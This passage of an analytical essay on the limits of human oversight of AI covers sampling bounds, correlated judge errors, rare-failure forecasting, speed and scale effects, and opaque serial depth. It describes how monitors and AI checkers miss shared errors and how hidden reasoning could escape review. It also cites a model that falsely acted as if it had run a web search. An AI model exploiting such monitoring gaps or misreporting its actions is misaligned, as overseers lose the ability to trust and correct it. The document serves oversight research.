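Keeping the bound to one expected failure always takes three times as many checks as uses, so the amount of human judgement grows in proportion to throughput. Sampling then no longer saves work, because an overseer who reviewed every output before release would need only ten million checks and could also stop each failure.

These are upper bounds, so the system may be much safer than the overseer can show, but it may not be. The medical system described earlier, which makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 answers, would have a 74% chance of passing the test of 3,000 outputs.

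Whether this is a problem depends on how much harm a failure does. If each one wastes $10, then 10,000 failures cost $100,000, or one cent per use, and 3,000 clean checks are plenty. If each failure could kill a patient, 3,000 are far too few.

### Comparing two systems

An overseer who only wants to know which of two systems is better often needs far fewer checks, and those checks don't have to be very careful. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to compare two classifiers, systems that here sort items into two categories, when people sometimes label items wrongly. Test designers often collect several labels for each item and use the majority label. Dorner and Hardt proved that, with a large enough budget, the best way to identify the more accurate classifier is to collect one label each for as many items as possible.

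For example, suppose one classifier is right 80% of the time and the other 75%, each label is right 75% of the time, and all the errors are independent. If 1,500 items get one label each, the better classifier has about a 95% chance of scoring higher. If 500 items get three labels each, the majority label is right 84% of the time, but that chance falls to about 90%. The extra labels correct some mistakes, but labeling new items helps more because it provides more cases where the two classifiers disagree.

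The proof assumes that each label is more likely to be right than wrong and that the errors don't favour the worse classifier. It covers only large budgets, but a numerical search through nearly five billion combinations of settings found no meaningful exception for smaller ones. The result applies to testing, whereas Mallen and Belrose studied the trade-off between cheap and good labels in training.

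Dorner and Hardt's finding doesn't carry over to rare disasters. They make an exception for cases where someone needs a precise failure rate instead of a ranking, and an overseer needs that rate to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. Their measure of accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Suppose system A makes a minor mistake in 5% of its answers. System B makes one in 3%, but one answer in 100,000 is a disaster that does as much harm as 10,000 minor mistakes. The average harm per answer, counted in minor mistakes, is 0.05 for A and 0.13 for B. A test of 10,000 answers from each would almost certainly favour B on accuracy, and there is about a 90% chance that no disaster would appear in it.

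Careless labels also make disasters harder to find. If a quick check wrongly reports a disaster in 1% of harmless answers, 100,000 checks of system B will produce about 1,000 false reports and one true one. Someone has to review them all carefully, so paying for several labels on the same item makes sense here.

### Copies that fail together

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent. Suppose 1,000 AI workers each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, about ten will fail in a typical round of work, and more than 25 almost never will. But if the workers are identical copies that always fail together, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten failures in both cases. A company that can cope with 25 failures at once is almost always safe with independent workers, but identical copies will overwhelm it about once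 every hundred rounds.

Checking more identical copies of an AI in the same situations adds no evidence about how often it fails. If 1,000 copies each pass a check in the same three situations, those 3,000 clean checks provide only as much evidence as three, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. An overseer has to sample many different situations and know which ones count as different for the AI.

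Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged 1,000 language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. In general, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

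How often pairs of models fail together doesn't determine how often all of them will. For example, three models might each fail half the time under either of two arrangements. In the first, either exactly one model fails or all three do. In the second, either none fails or exactly two do. If the four possible outcomes in each arrangement are equally likely, any two models fail independently of each other in both. Yet all three fail together a quarter of the time in the first arrangement and never in the second.

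Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in practice. In that study, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. The problem may get worse as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

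Shared errors matter even more when one AI system checks another, because the checker then approves the mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ (a different quantity from Christiano's ρ), both accept the same false claim with probability

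p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but this can be as high as 5%. At 5%, the checker catches none of the more accurate model's mistakes.

Choosing a checker from a different model family may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker would usually help more than one from a different family.

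An overseer can detect some shared errors without human labels, for example by asking both models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. A model that says yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error. But if both models consistently reverse the two answers, this test can't distinguish them from models that are right.

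### Forecasting rare failures

Developers have started to use random samples of real conversations to predict how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. AI graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This method nearly meets the condition that the sample and the work in use come from the same source. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of ordinary test questions.

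Across several models in the GPT-5 series, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was about "calculator hacking", where the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, so even small departures from the same-source condition can cause large forecast errors.

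According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simulating deployment can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A model's replies vary, so a query that gets a harmless reply once might get a harmful one in 10,000 attempts. The probability of a harmful reply therefore provides more information than a single pass or fail. The researchers estimated this probability for every query in a small test, looked at how it rose among the ten riskiest, and extended the trend to larger numbers of queries.

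Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the method's assumption, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then produce harm about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

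In tests of whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Such forecasts are useful warnings, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about a possible disaster. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled. They always drew both sets from the same source, but real users may change their questions once they learn what a model can do.

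Estimating the probability for each query itself takes many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply once in ten attempts and the original gives it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. In 500 attempts, the altered model would produce about 50 such replies, which is enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

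The same experiments show how little a few checks can reveal. When the researchers took a single reply to each of 313 harmful requests, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they took 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. Rewording a request could also change the risk, and one harmless-looking rewrite raised the probability of a harmful reply from another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 19%. The method requires access to the model's internal workings. It also relies on an AI judge to recognise harm, and Angell and colleagues caution that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge misses.

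Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, set out to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They split a rare event into a chain of likelier ones, so that a one-in-a-million event might become six steps with a probability of one in ten each. Some older methods search for inputs that trigger the event and return an estimate of exactly zero if they find none. Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate than the best alternative, but when they penalised underestimates heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate did better. They tested their method only on models with one to four layers, and the rare event was the model producing a particular next word or word fragment.

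## When speed changes what counts as a good result

Votes, debates and careful sampling all take time, and some tasks are over in seconds. Christiano set real-time tasks aside in 2015 because they leave an expert no time to consult AI assistants, but he thought it might be worth returning to them. The tasks that most need his method are those people can define only by demonstrating them, and these often happen in real time.

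People use the word "speed" for four different problems:

- A person is too slow to act, but can judge a recording afterwards.
- Other fast actors respond before anyone can judge, so the result depends on the whole exchange.
- Being first is itself the prize.
- An action does irreversible harm before a verdict arrives.

The value claim can still hold when reactions are slow and verdicts come late, but it is doubtful when others respond quickly or when the prize goes to whoever is first.

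### Judging a recording

A car's driving software might adjust the steering and brakes 50 times a second, too fast for anyone to approve each adjustment. But a driving instructor can compare recordings of two attempts at the same bend, replay them at a tenth of the speed and have an assistant measure how close each car came to a cyclist. Taking a week to decide doesn't change which attempt was better. The delay slows training, which is the latency problem Shlegeris described, but the value claim holds and amplification can work as planned. Christiano's obstacle therefore applies much more to demonstrating a real-time task than to judging one.

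*Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) discusses training methods in which a person blocks an AI system's catastrophic actions. Saunders points out that in a simulation, people can let the catastrophe happen and step in afterwards. Blocking it might still save time if the simulation would otherwise end early or spend a long time in a failed state.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

A recording is less useful when other fast actors respond to what the system does. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the sequence of events from the official report by two US regulators,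 the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them, worth about $1.9 billion, while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange halts E-mini trading |
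| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes after five seconds, and the price stabilises and soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities go through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The fund group wanted to protect shares it already owned against a fall, an ordinary reason to sell. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however quickly that meant selling. This rule speeds up selling whenever volume rises, even without new demand, though it looks cautious because it keeps the seller a small part of the market. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, about the average rate it reached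 before the halt.

Someone has to hold those contracts until longer-term buyers arrive. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of the short-term traders who usually do this, purchases minus sales, never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Suppose longer-term buyers would take 2,000 contracts a minute at close to the current price. If 2,700 are sold each minute, the short-term traders have to absorb the other 700, and they reach their limit in under nine minutes. If only 250 are sold each minute, the longer-term buyers can take them all.

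The second rate is close to a real case. According to the official report, the same fund group had earlier run a selling program at least this large, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. An overseer would probably have approved that sale. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the earlier program also took account of price and time, and the market on 6 May was already unusually volatile. But it suggests a rank reversal, in which selling was better than not selling at the slow pace and worse at the fast one.

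The overseer could judge the plan and its pace together, as a defender of the value claim might suggest. That would give the right answer, but it would make speed part of the quality judgment. The overseer would also have to predict how everyone else would respond that afternoon, and FOW reports that about 250 firms traded the E-mini between two and three o'clock.

The instructor can watch both attempts at the bend, but even complete trading records show only the trading that took place. To find out what would have happened if the program had aimed for 4% of volume, investigators need a model of how every other trader would have reacted. They may also disagree about what one trader did. Kirilenko and colleagues mention that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never submitted orders priced to trade immediately, while two academics found that half its orders were.

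Watching the other programs on quiet days would not have given much warning either. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three previous days, second by second, and found that the relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' buying and selling did not change when the price collapsed. An overseer who had approved the traders' behaviour on Monday would have seen the same behaviour during Thursday's crash, when the market could no longer cope with the selling.

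### AI agents as traders

Central banks are now preparing for similar exchanges between AI agents. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Reuters, 2026) describes simulations of "herding", in which many agents sell together and deepen a market fall. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a person to check every agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on whether officials need circuit breakers or kill switches that can limit or stop trading across a whole market, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, 2026).

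Bank deposits raise the same problem. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). Suppose 100,000 customers each have an agent that moves their savings to whichever bank looks safest. Each transfer may be good for the customer. If a bank loses these deposits over six months, it can sell assets in an orderly way to cover the withdrawals, but if it loses them in ten minutes, it may fail even if it was sound beforehand. These warnings concern possible events, and the central banks' simulations will be only as informative as their models of how the agents react to each other.

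### When being first is the prize

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares at £10.00, and news arrives that makes them worth £10.03. The firm tries to withdraw its offer while nine rivals try to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If all ten firms are equally fast, a rival's message arrives first nine times out of ten. The firm covers such losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, which raises costs for ordinary investors.

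Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied these races using price data recorded to the millisecond. One of their examples compares the E-mini, which trades in Chicago, with a fund in New York that follows the same index. Over an hour the two prices move almost identically, but over a millisecond they hardly move together, so a fast trader can profit from the difference. Between 2005 and 2011, competition shortened the typical opportunity from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each one stayed about the same.

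This is why they consider the race wasteful. A company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip for messages between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13. A trader who uses it gains an advantage only until the others use it too. Prices do reflect news slightly sooner, but three milliseconds matter very little to someone saving for retirement.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) later measured the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using exchange messages that include failed attempts and so identify losers as well as winners. They found about one race a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. The most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading* reports their estimate that about $5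 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

Which of two trading programs is better can depend on how fast their rivals are. Suppose program A estimates the value of shares roughly and reacts in 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), while program B estimates it accurately and reacts in 20. If the rivals take 30 microseconds, either program would always beat them, and B would make more money because its estimates are better. If the rivals take 15, B would always lose to them, so A would be better. An overseer who studies only the estimates will choose B in both cases.

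Budish and colleagues proposed removing the reward for speed through frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, then carries out all the trades at the one price where supply matches demand. Orders in the same batch compete on price, not arrival time. A's lead of 10 microseconds helps only if news arrives near the end of a batch, when A can still react in time and B can't. With a lead of δ and an interval of τ, that happens with probability δ/τ, here 10/100,000, or once in 10,000 pieces of news. The rest of the time the better estimate wins, so an overseer can again compare A and B by studying their estimates without time pressure.

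A tenth of a second is still far too short for a person to approve a trade. Batch auctions help because they let a slow review of the program's estimates help predict how well it will do. But a single firm can't get this benefit by choosing to wait, because its rivals would win every race, so the exchange has to change the rules for everyone.

The E-mini's five-second halt in 2010 worked in a similar way. Traders could submit, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction set a new price. The price then stabilised, though we can't tell from one event how much the halt contributed. The halt applied only to the E-mini, and extreme trades continued in other securities.

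### When the harm comes before the verdict

A car on a motorway travels about 45 metres in the second and a half that a person might need to notice a problem and brake. Saunders says that even in self-driving cars, safety drivers can struggle to detect a fault and intervene in time. The value claim and the judgement claim can both hold here, because hitting a barrier is worse than missing it at any speed and the driver knows it, but a correct judgement doesn't help the passengers if it comes after the collision.

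The overseer's verdict has to arrive before the harm becomes irreversible. Sometimes the system can wait for it. In Saunders's example, a person reviews a chatbot's messages before users see them, and nothing terrible happens if a message is late. A car at motorway speed can't safely wait, so the overseer has to approve in advance how the software will behave in a whole class of situations.

People can also make more actions reversible. After the 2010 flash crash, the exchanges cancelled the trades made at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m. This let officials correct some of the damage after they had seen the whole episode. A car crash or a stolen password can't be reversed this way.

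### Thinking that a team cannot share out

Adding people to an overseer's team can get more thinking done before a deadline, but only if they can divide it up. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one each square may depend on the one before, so extra people mostly have to wait. The two puzzles can require the same total work, but the hard one has greater serial depth, meaning that more steps have to happen one after another.

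The formal definition uses circuits, in which each layer works on the results of the previous one. A problem of size N is parallel if a circuit can solve it with the number of components bounded by a fixed power of N and the number of layers bounded by a fixed power of log N. If N is a million, log N is about 20, so a bound of log N squared allows only about 400 layers. Liu and colleagues call problems outside this class inherently serial. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently are inherently serial.

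A task can have many steps without being deep. The repeated shuffles in Christiano's 2018 experiments are an example, because about 20 rounds of doubling are enough to work out the effect of a million shuffles. By contrast, Rule 110 is a simple program with eight rules that turn each cell in a row on or off based on its current state and its two neighbours. Nobody knows a general way to find a cell's state after a million updates without computing most of the updates in between.

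Suppose a piece of reasoning has a million steps of this kind, and one person can work through 50 a day. A relay of Christiano's one-day workers would need 20,000 days, or about 55 years, and hiring more of them would not speed it up. An AI system that takes 1,000 steps a second would finish in about 17 minutes.

Checking is much easier to divide among people. If the AI system writes down every step, 20,000 people can check 50 steps each on the same day. Liu and colleagues note that a computer can also check a guessed sequence of steps in parallel, but the number of guesses needed to find a correct sequence grows exponentially with its length. Overseers don't have to guess, because the AI system supplies the sequence. A large team of people who each work briefly is therefore a poor substitute for a fast thinker, but it may be able to check the thinker's work if the record is complete and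 each step makes sense on its own.

It isn't clear how often oversight involves problems this deep. Liu and colleagues point to mathematics tests on which models did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote over several shorter ones, when both methods used the same amount of text. But voting is a crude way to use many workers, and a team that divided the problem well might do better. The theory also covers only the hardest cases of each problem, and an approximate answer may be enough. For example, an engineer can often tell that a bridge will stand without calculating how every part will move.

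Checking also depends on the AI system's steps being readable. Most current language models have a fixed number of layers, so any long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text they write while reasoning. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) defined opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a tool that does the same for other neural networks.

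*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) develops a version of the measure meant to track worrying changes in how companies design models. For a standard model, the depth is proportional to the number of layers. If a model with 100 layers could feed its unreadable internal state back into itself 10,000 times, it might carry out a million dependent steps without producing anything for 20,000 people to check. A low depth limits how long a chain of reasoning the model can leave out of its written steps, though it doesn't guarantee that those steps are honest.

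## When scale changes what counts as a good result

Making AI systems wait for a verdict would solve many of the problems caused by speed, but not those caused by volume. An overseer can study one piece of work for a month, judge it correctly, and still be wrong about the effects of a million pieces like it. Each piece may take something from other people or compete with the rest for scarce attention. Pieces that are harmless alone may do damage in combination, or each may do a harm too small to notice.

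### Jobs that someone else would have got

Helping someone find a job benefits that person, but the benefit to a whole city depends on whether the job would otherwise have gone to someone else. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied this question using a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work.

An ordinary trial would give help to some people at random and compare them with the rest. That comparison can't distinguish a new job from one that somebody without help would otherwise have got, so the researchers randomised twice. They first randomly assigned each of 235 labour markets, such as cities, a share of eligible job seekers to help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Then they randomly chose which eligible people in each place would get help. They could then compare people without help in a 75% city with people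 in a 0% city. If the programme took no jobs from others, the two groups should have done equally well.

After eight months, people in the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those outside it. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains were temporary and seemed to come partly at the expense of eligible people who got no help. This was especially true in weak labour markets and where educated job seekers competed mainly with each other. The programme seemed to have "very little net benefits".

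An extreme case shows how an ordinary trial can mislead. Suppose a city has 100 job seekers and 30 vacancies, so each person has a 30% chance of getting a job. Fifty of them get coaching and win 20 of the jobs, which raises their chance to 40% and lowers everyone else's to 20%. A trial would measure a gain of 20 percentage points, although as many people are out of work as before. If all 100 get coaching, each person's chance returns to 30%, even though the city has paid to coach everyone.

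Displacement can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose coaching raises one person's chance of getting a job by ten percentage points, and training for a trade that is short of workers raises it by six. Coaching is better for one person, but training is better for the whole city as long as the trade still has vacancies, because the gains from coaching cancel out when everyone is coached. An overseer comparing two AI-written job applications faces the same problem, since neither text shows who will lose out on an interview.

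The French experiment is strong evidence that displacement happens, because it randomized both who got help and how many of their competitors did. It is weaker evidence of how much displacement to expect elsewhere, since the same help might displace far fewer people in a city where employers are struggling to hire.

### Records that reveal more together

One record of a phone's location at 3 a.m. shows where its owner was that night, but thirty show where the owner lives. Daytime records add where the owner works, worships and sees a doctor. An overseer who approved the first record would have no new reason to reject the thirtieth. A month of hourly records has only 720 entries but 258,840 pairs to compare.

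The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

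This kind of accumulation can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one tracking system records which building a phone is in, and another records only the district. The first is better for finding a lost phone. If a company keeps the records of millions of people for years, the second may be better, because its records expose much less about each person's life. Where the ranking changes depends on how much people value privacy, but you can't find that point by looking at a single record.

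A newer ruling complicates the example. In Chatrie v. United States, decided on 29 June 2026, police investigating a credit union robbery had used a geofence warrant, a warrant for a company's information about phones near a crime scene around the time of the crime. They had sought only two hours of data, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), but the Court held that this was a search too. According to the opinion, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police intrude on a protected interest when they demand such records, "even though for only a limited time".

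If two hours of location records already deserve protection, then records can be harmful even before someone collects many of them. Two months of records still reveal far more than two hours, but how much they reveal is a separate question from whether collecting them counts as a search. A geofence request also accumulates records across people, because it covers everyone who was near the scene.

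Protecting short records makes it easier to judge requests one at a time. If protection began only after a certain number of days, a judge would need to know what other records the police already held. Under a rule that also covers two hours, the judge can decide whether a request is a search without knowing this, but would still need to know it to estimate the total loss of privacy.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

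The value of an accurate report of a security flaw depends on somebody fixing the flaw, even though the report looks like good work at any scale. AI systems now find flaws much faster than people can repair them.

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning those of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

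By 2 November the gap was much larger. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its open-source work gives these figures for flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

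The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers and that the firms had not independently checked. Patches take time, so more of the 5,087 will eventually get one.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gives a more critical count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but marked only 15 more as fixed, for a total of 217. Anthropic's own total is 629, and Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. Anthropic counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they replied, while VulnCheck counts only those with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The larger figure seems the better measure of repairs, but it still leaves more than 4,400 reported flaws without a known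 patch.

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, which transfers data over the internet and has an estimated thirty billion installations. Stenberg (2026) wrote in May, in *curl up 2026 summary*, that the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. The quality of the reports was "way higher than ever before". He was spending almost all his time on them and worried about the health of his team.

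The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. They caught up on neglected work and knew of no emergency that followed. But Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that by October they were preparing fixes for 22 flaws, including one serious enough that they brought the release forward. They learned of that flaw from a report, so a permanent pause could have left it unfixed.

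Reviewing reports before sending them would spare maintainers some work, but reviewers are short of time too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. The new service offers projects the reports without that review. Curl signed up, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email.

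Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers initially classed five of the reports as low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have introduced the weakness it described.

Of the 45 reports in this batch, 41 (91%) identified a real problem but only 11% identified a vulnerability, so whether the batch was good depends on which of these is being measured. Curl had also raised its standard. Because so many reports were arriving, the maintainers had begun to treat the most far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, including some that they would once have called vulnerabilities. An accurate report of a very unlikely problem therefore no longer merits a formal security notice, as it did when reports were rare.

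The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. A second report of the same flaw can be as accurate as the first and still be useless to the people who receive it. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the findings help, though it is a reasonable measure of their individual quality.

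Congestion can even reverse the ranking of two scanners. Suppose a project's maintainers can examine 50 reports a month, in random order. A thorough scanner sends 45 reports per scan, five of them about real vulnerabilities. A selective one sends six, of which four are real. After a single scan, the maintainers can read every report, so the thorough scanner is better because it helps them find five vulnerabilities rather than four. If each scanner runs on ten different parts of the code, the thorough one sends 450 reports. The maintainers read 50 of them and find about six vulnerabilities. The selective scanner sends 60 reports, and the maintainers find about 33 vulnerabilities by reading 50 of them.

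### Harms too small to notice

Maintainers know they are overloaded, but the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a case where nobody can detect what any single person has done. In the ordinary version, each of a thousand torturers turns a dial that puts a different victim in severe pain. In the other version, each dial slightly raises the current for all thousand victims. Sanchez describes each increase as too small for any victim to notice, but together the torturers inflict as much pain as before.

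An overseer who judges each act separately will approve all thousand. The overseer could interview every victim before and after one turn of the dial, and nobody would report feeling worse. Parfit thought these torturers act just as wrongly as the ordinary ones. In Sanchez's account, Parfit's point is that people should also ask whether an act belongs to a pattern of similar conduct that does harm.

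Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) begins with a factory owner who releases poisonous waste into a stream, which kills a girl in the village below. That case is easy to judge by its consequences, because the girl would have lived if the owner had not released the waste. In the case of the thousand torturers, no victim can point to a comparable difference made by any one torturer.

A standard reply is to count small or unlikely harms at their expected size, not as zero. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers use for rare accidents, handles such harms better than Parfit's account.

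Suppose each victim rates their pain from 0 to 10, and a thousand turns of the dial take the rating from 0 to 10, so some of the turns must raise it. If ten of them raise it by one point each, a turn picked at random has a 1% chance of raising a particular victim's rating. Across a thousand victims, the expected total increase from that turn is ten points, the same as when a torturer takes a single victim from 0 to 10.

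The calculation still works if ratings are vague and a victim could give the same current a 5 or a 6, because each turn of the dial can make a 6 slightly more likely. But the overseer needs to know that the machines are connected to a thousand people and how much pain the full current causes. The overseer can't learn either fact from one victim's reaction to a single turn.

If every turn adds the same amount of pain, each turn is equally bad whether one torturer acts or a thousand do. The number of torturers then doesn't change the ranking, so the value claim can hold while the judgement claim fails. But the number of people each act affects can change it. Suppose an AI system saves its user ten seconds by taking up shared network capacity, which delays everyone else by a thousandth of a second. With 100 other people on the network, the total loss is a tenth of a second and the trade is worth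 making. At 10,000 people, the loss equals the gain. With ten million, the system wastes nearly three hours of other people's time for every ten seconds it saves, which is a rank reversal even though no individual would notice the delay.

### Charging each item for its effect on the rest

A defender of the split can accept all these cases and still want to judge work one piece at a time. Congestion charges suggest how. A driver knows how long a trip will take but has little reason to think about the delay it causes for others. If the charge equals the cost of that delay, each driver can decide alone whether the trip is worthwhile, and the decision will still account for its effect on everyone else on the road.

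The same idea gives each piece of work a marginal score, which is the change in total value from adding it to the work already in use. For the items of type A in the earlier example, each worth 10 − 0.01n when n are in use, the total value is V(n) = n(10 − 0.01n). The effect of adding one more is

V(n + 1) − V(n) = 9.99 − 0.02n,

or about 10 − 0.02n. With 300 items in use, for example, a new one is worth 6.99 by itself, but it also takes 0.01 from each of the other 300. Subtracting this charge of 3 leaves 3.99.

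| Items in use | Value of each item | Total value | Effect of adding one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 900 | +7.99 |
| 300 | 7 | 2,100 | +3.99 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | −0.01 |
| 700 | 3 | 2,100 | −4.01 |

When 700 items are in use, each has a value of 3 and so still looks worth having, but each additional item reduces the total value by about 4. An overseer who used the marginal score would have stopped at 500.

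This repair preserves much of the split. The overseer can still judge how good each item is on its own, while someone else calculates the charge and updates it as n changes. If every item burdens the others equally, all items have the same charge, so their ranking stays the same and only the minimum acceptable quality rises. If some items burden the others more, the charges grow at different rates and the ranking can reverse.

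Stenberg complains that AI-written reports to curl run to hundreds of lines however complex the problem is. A long report may be slightly more informative than a short one about the same flaw, and so better for a maintainer with a free afternoon, but the short one is better when 44 other reports are waiting.

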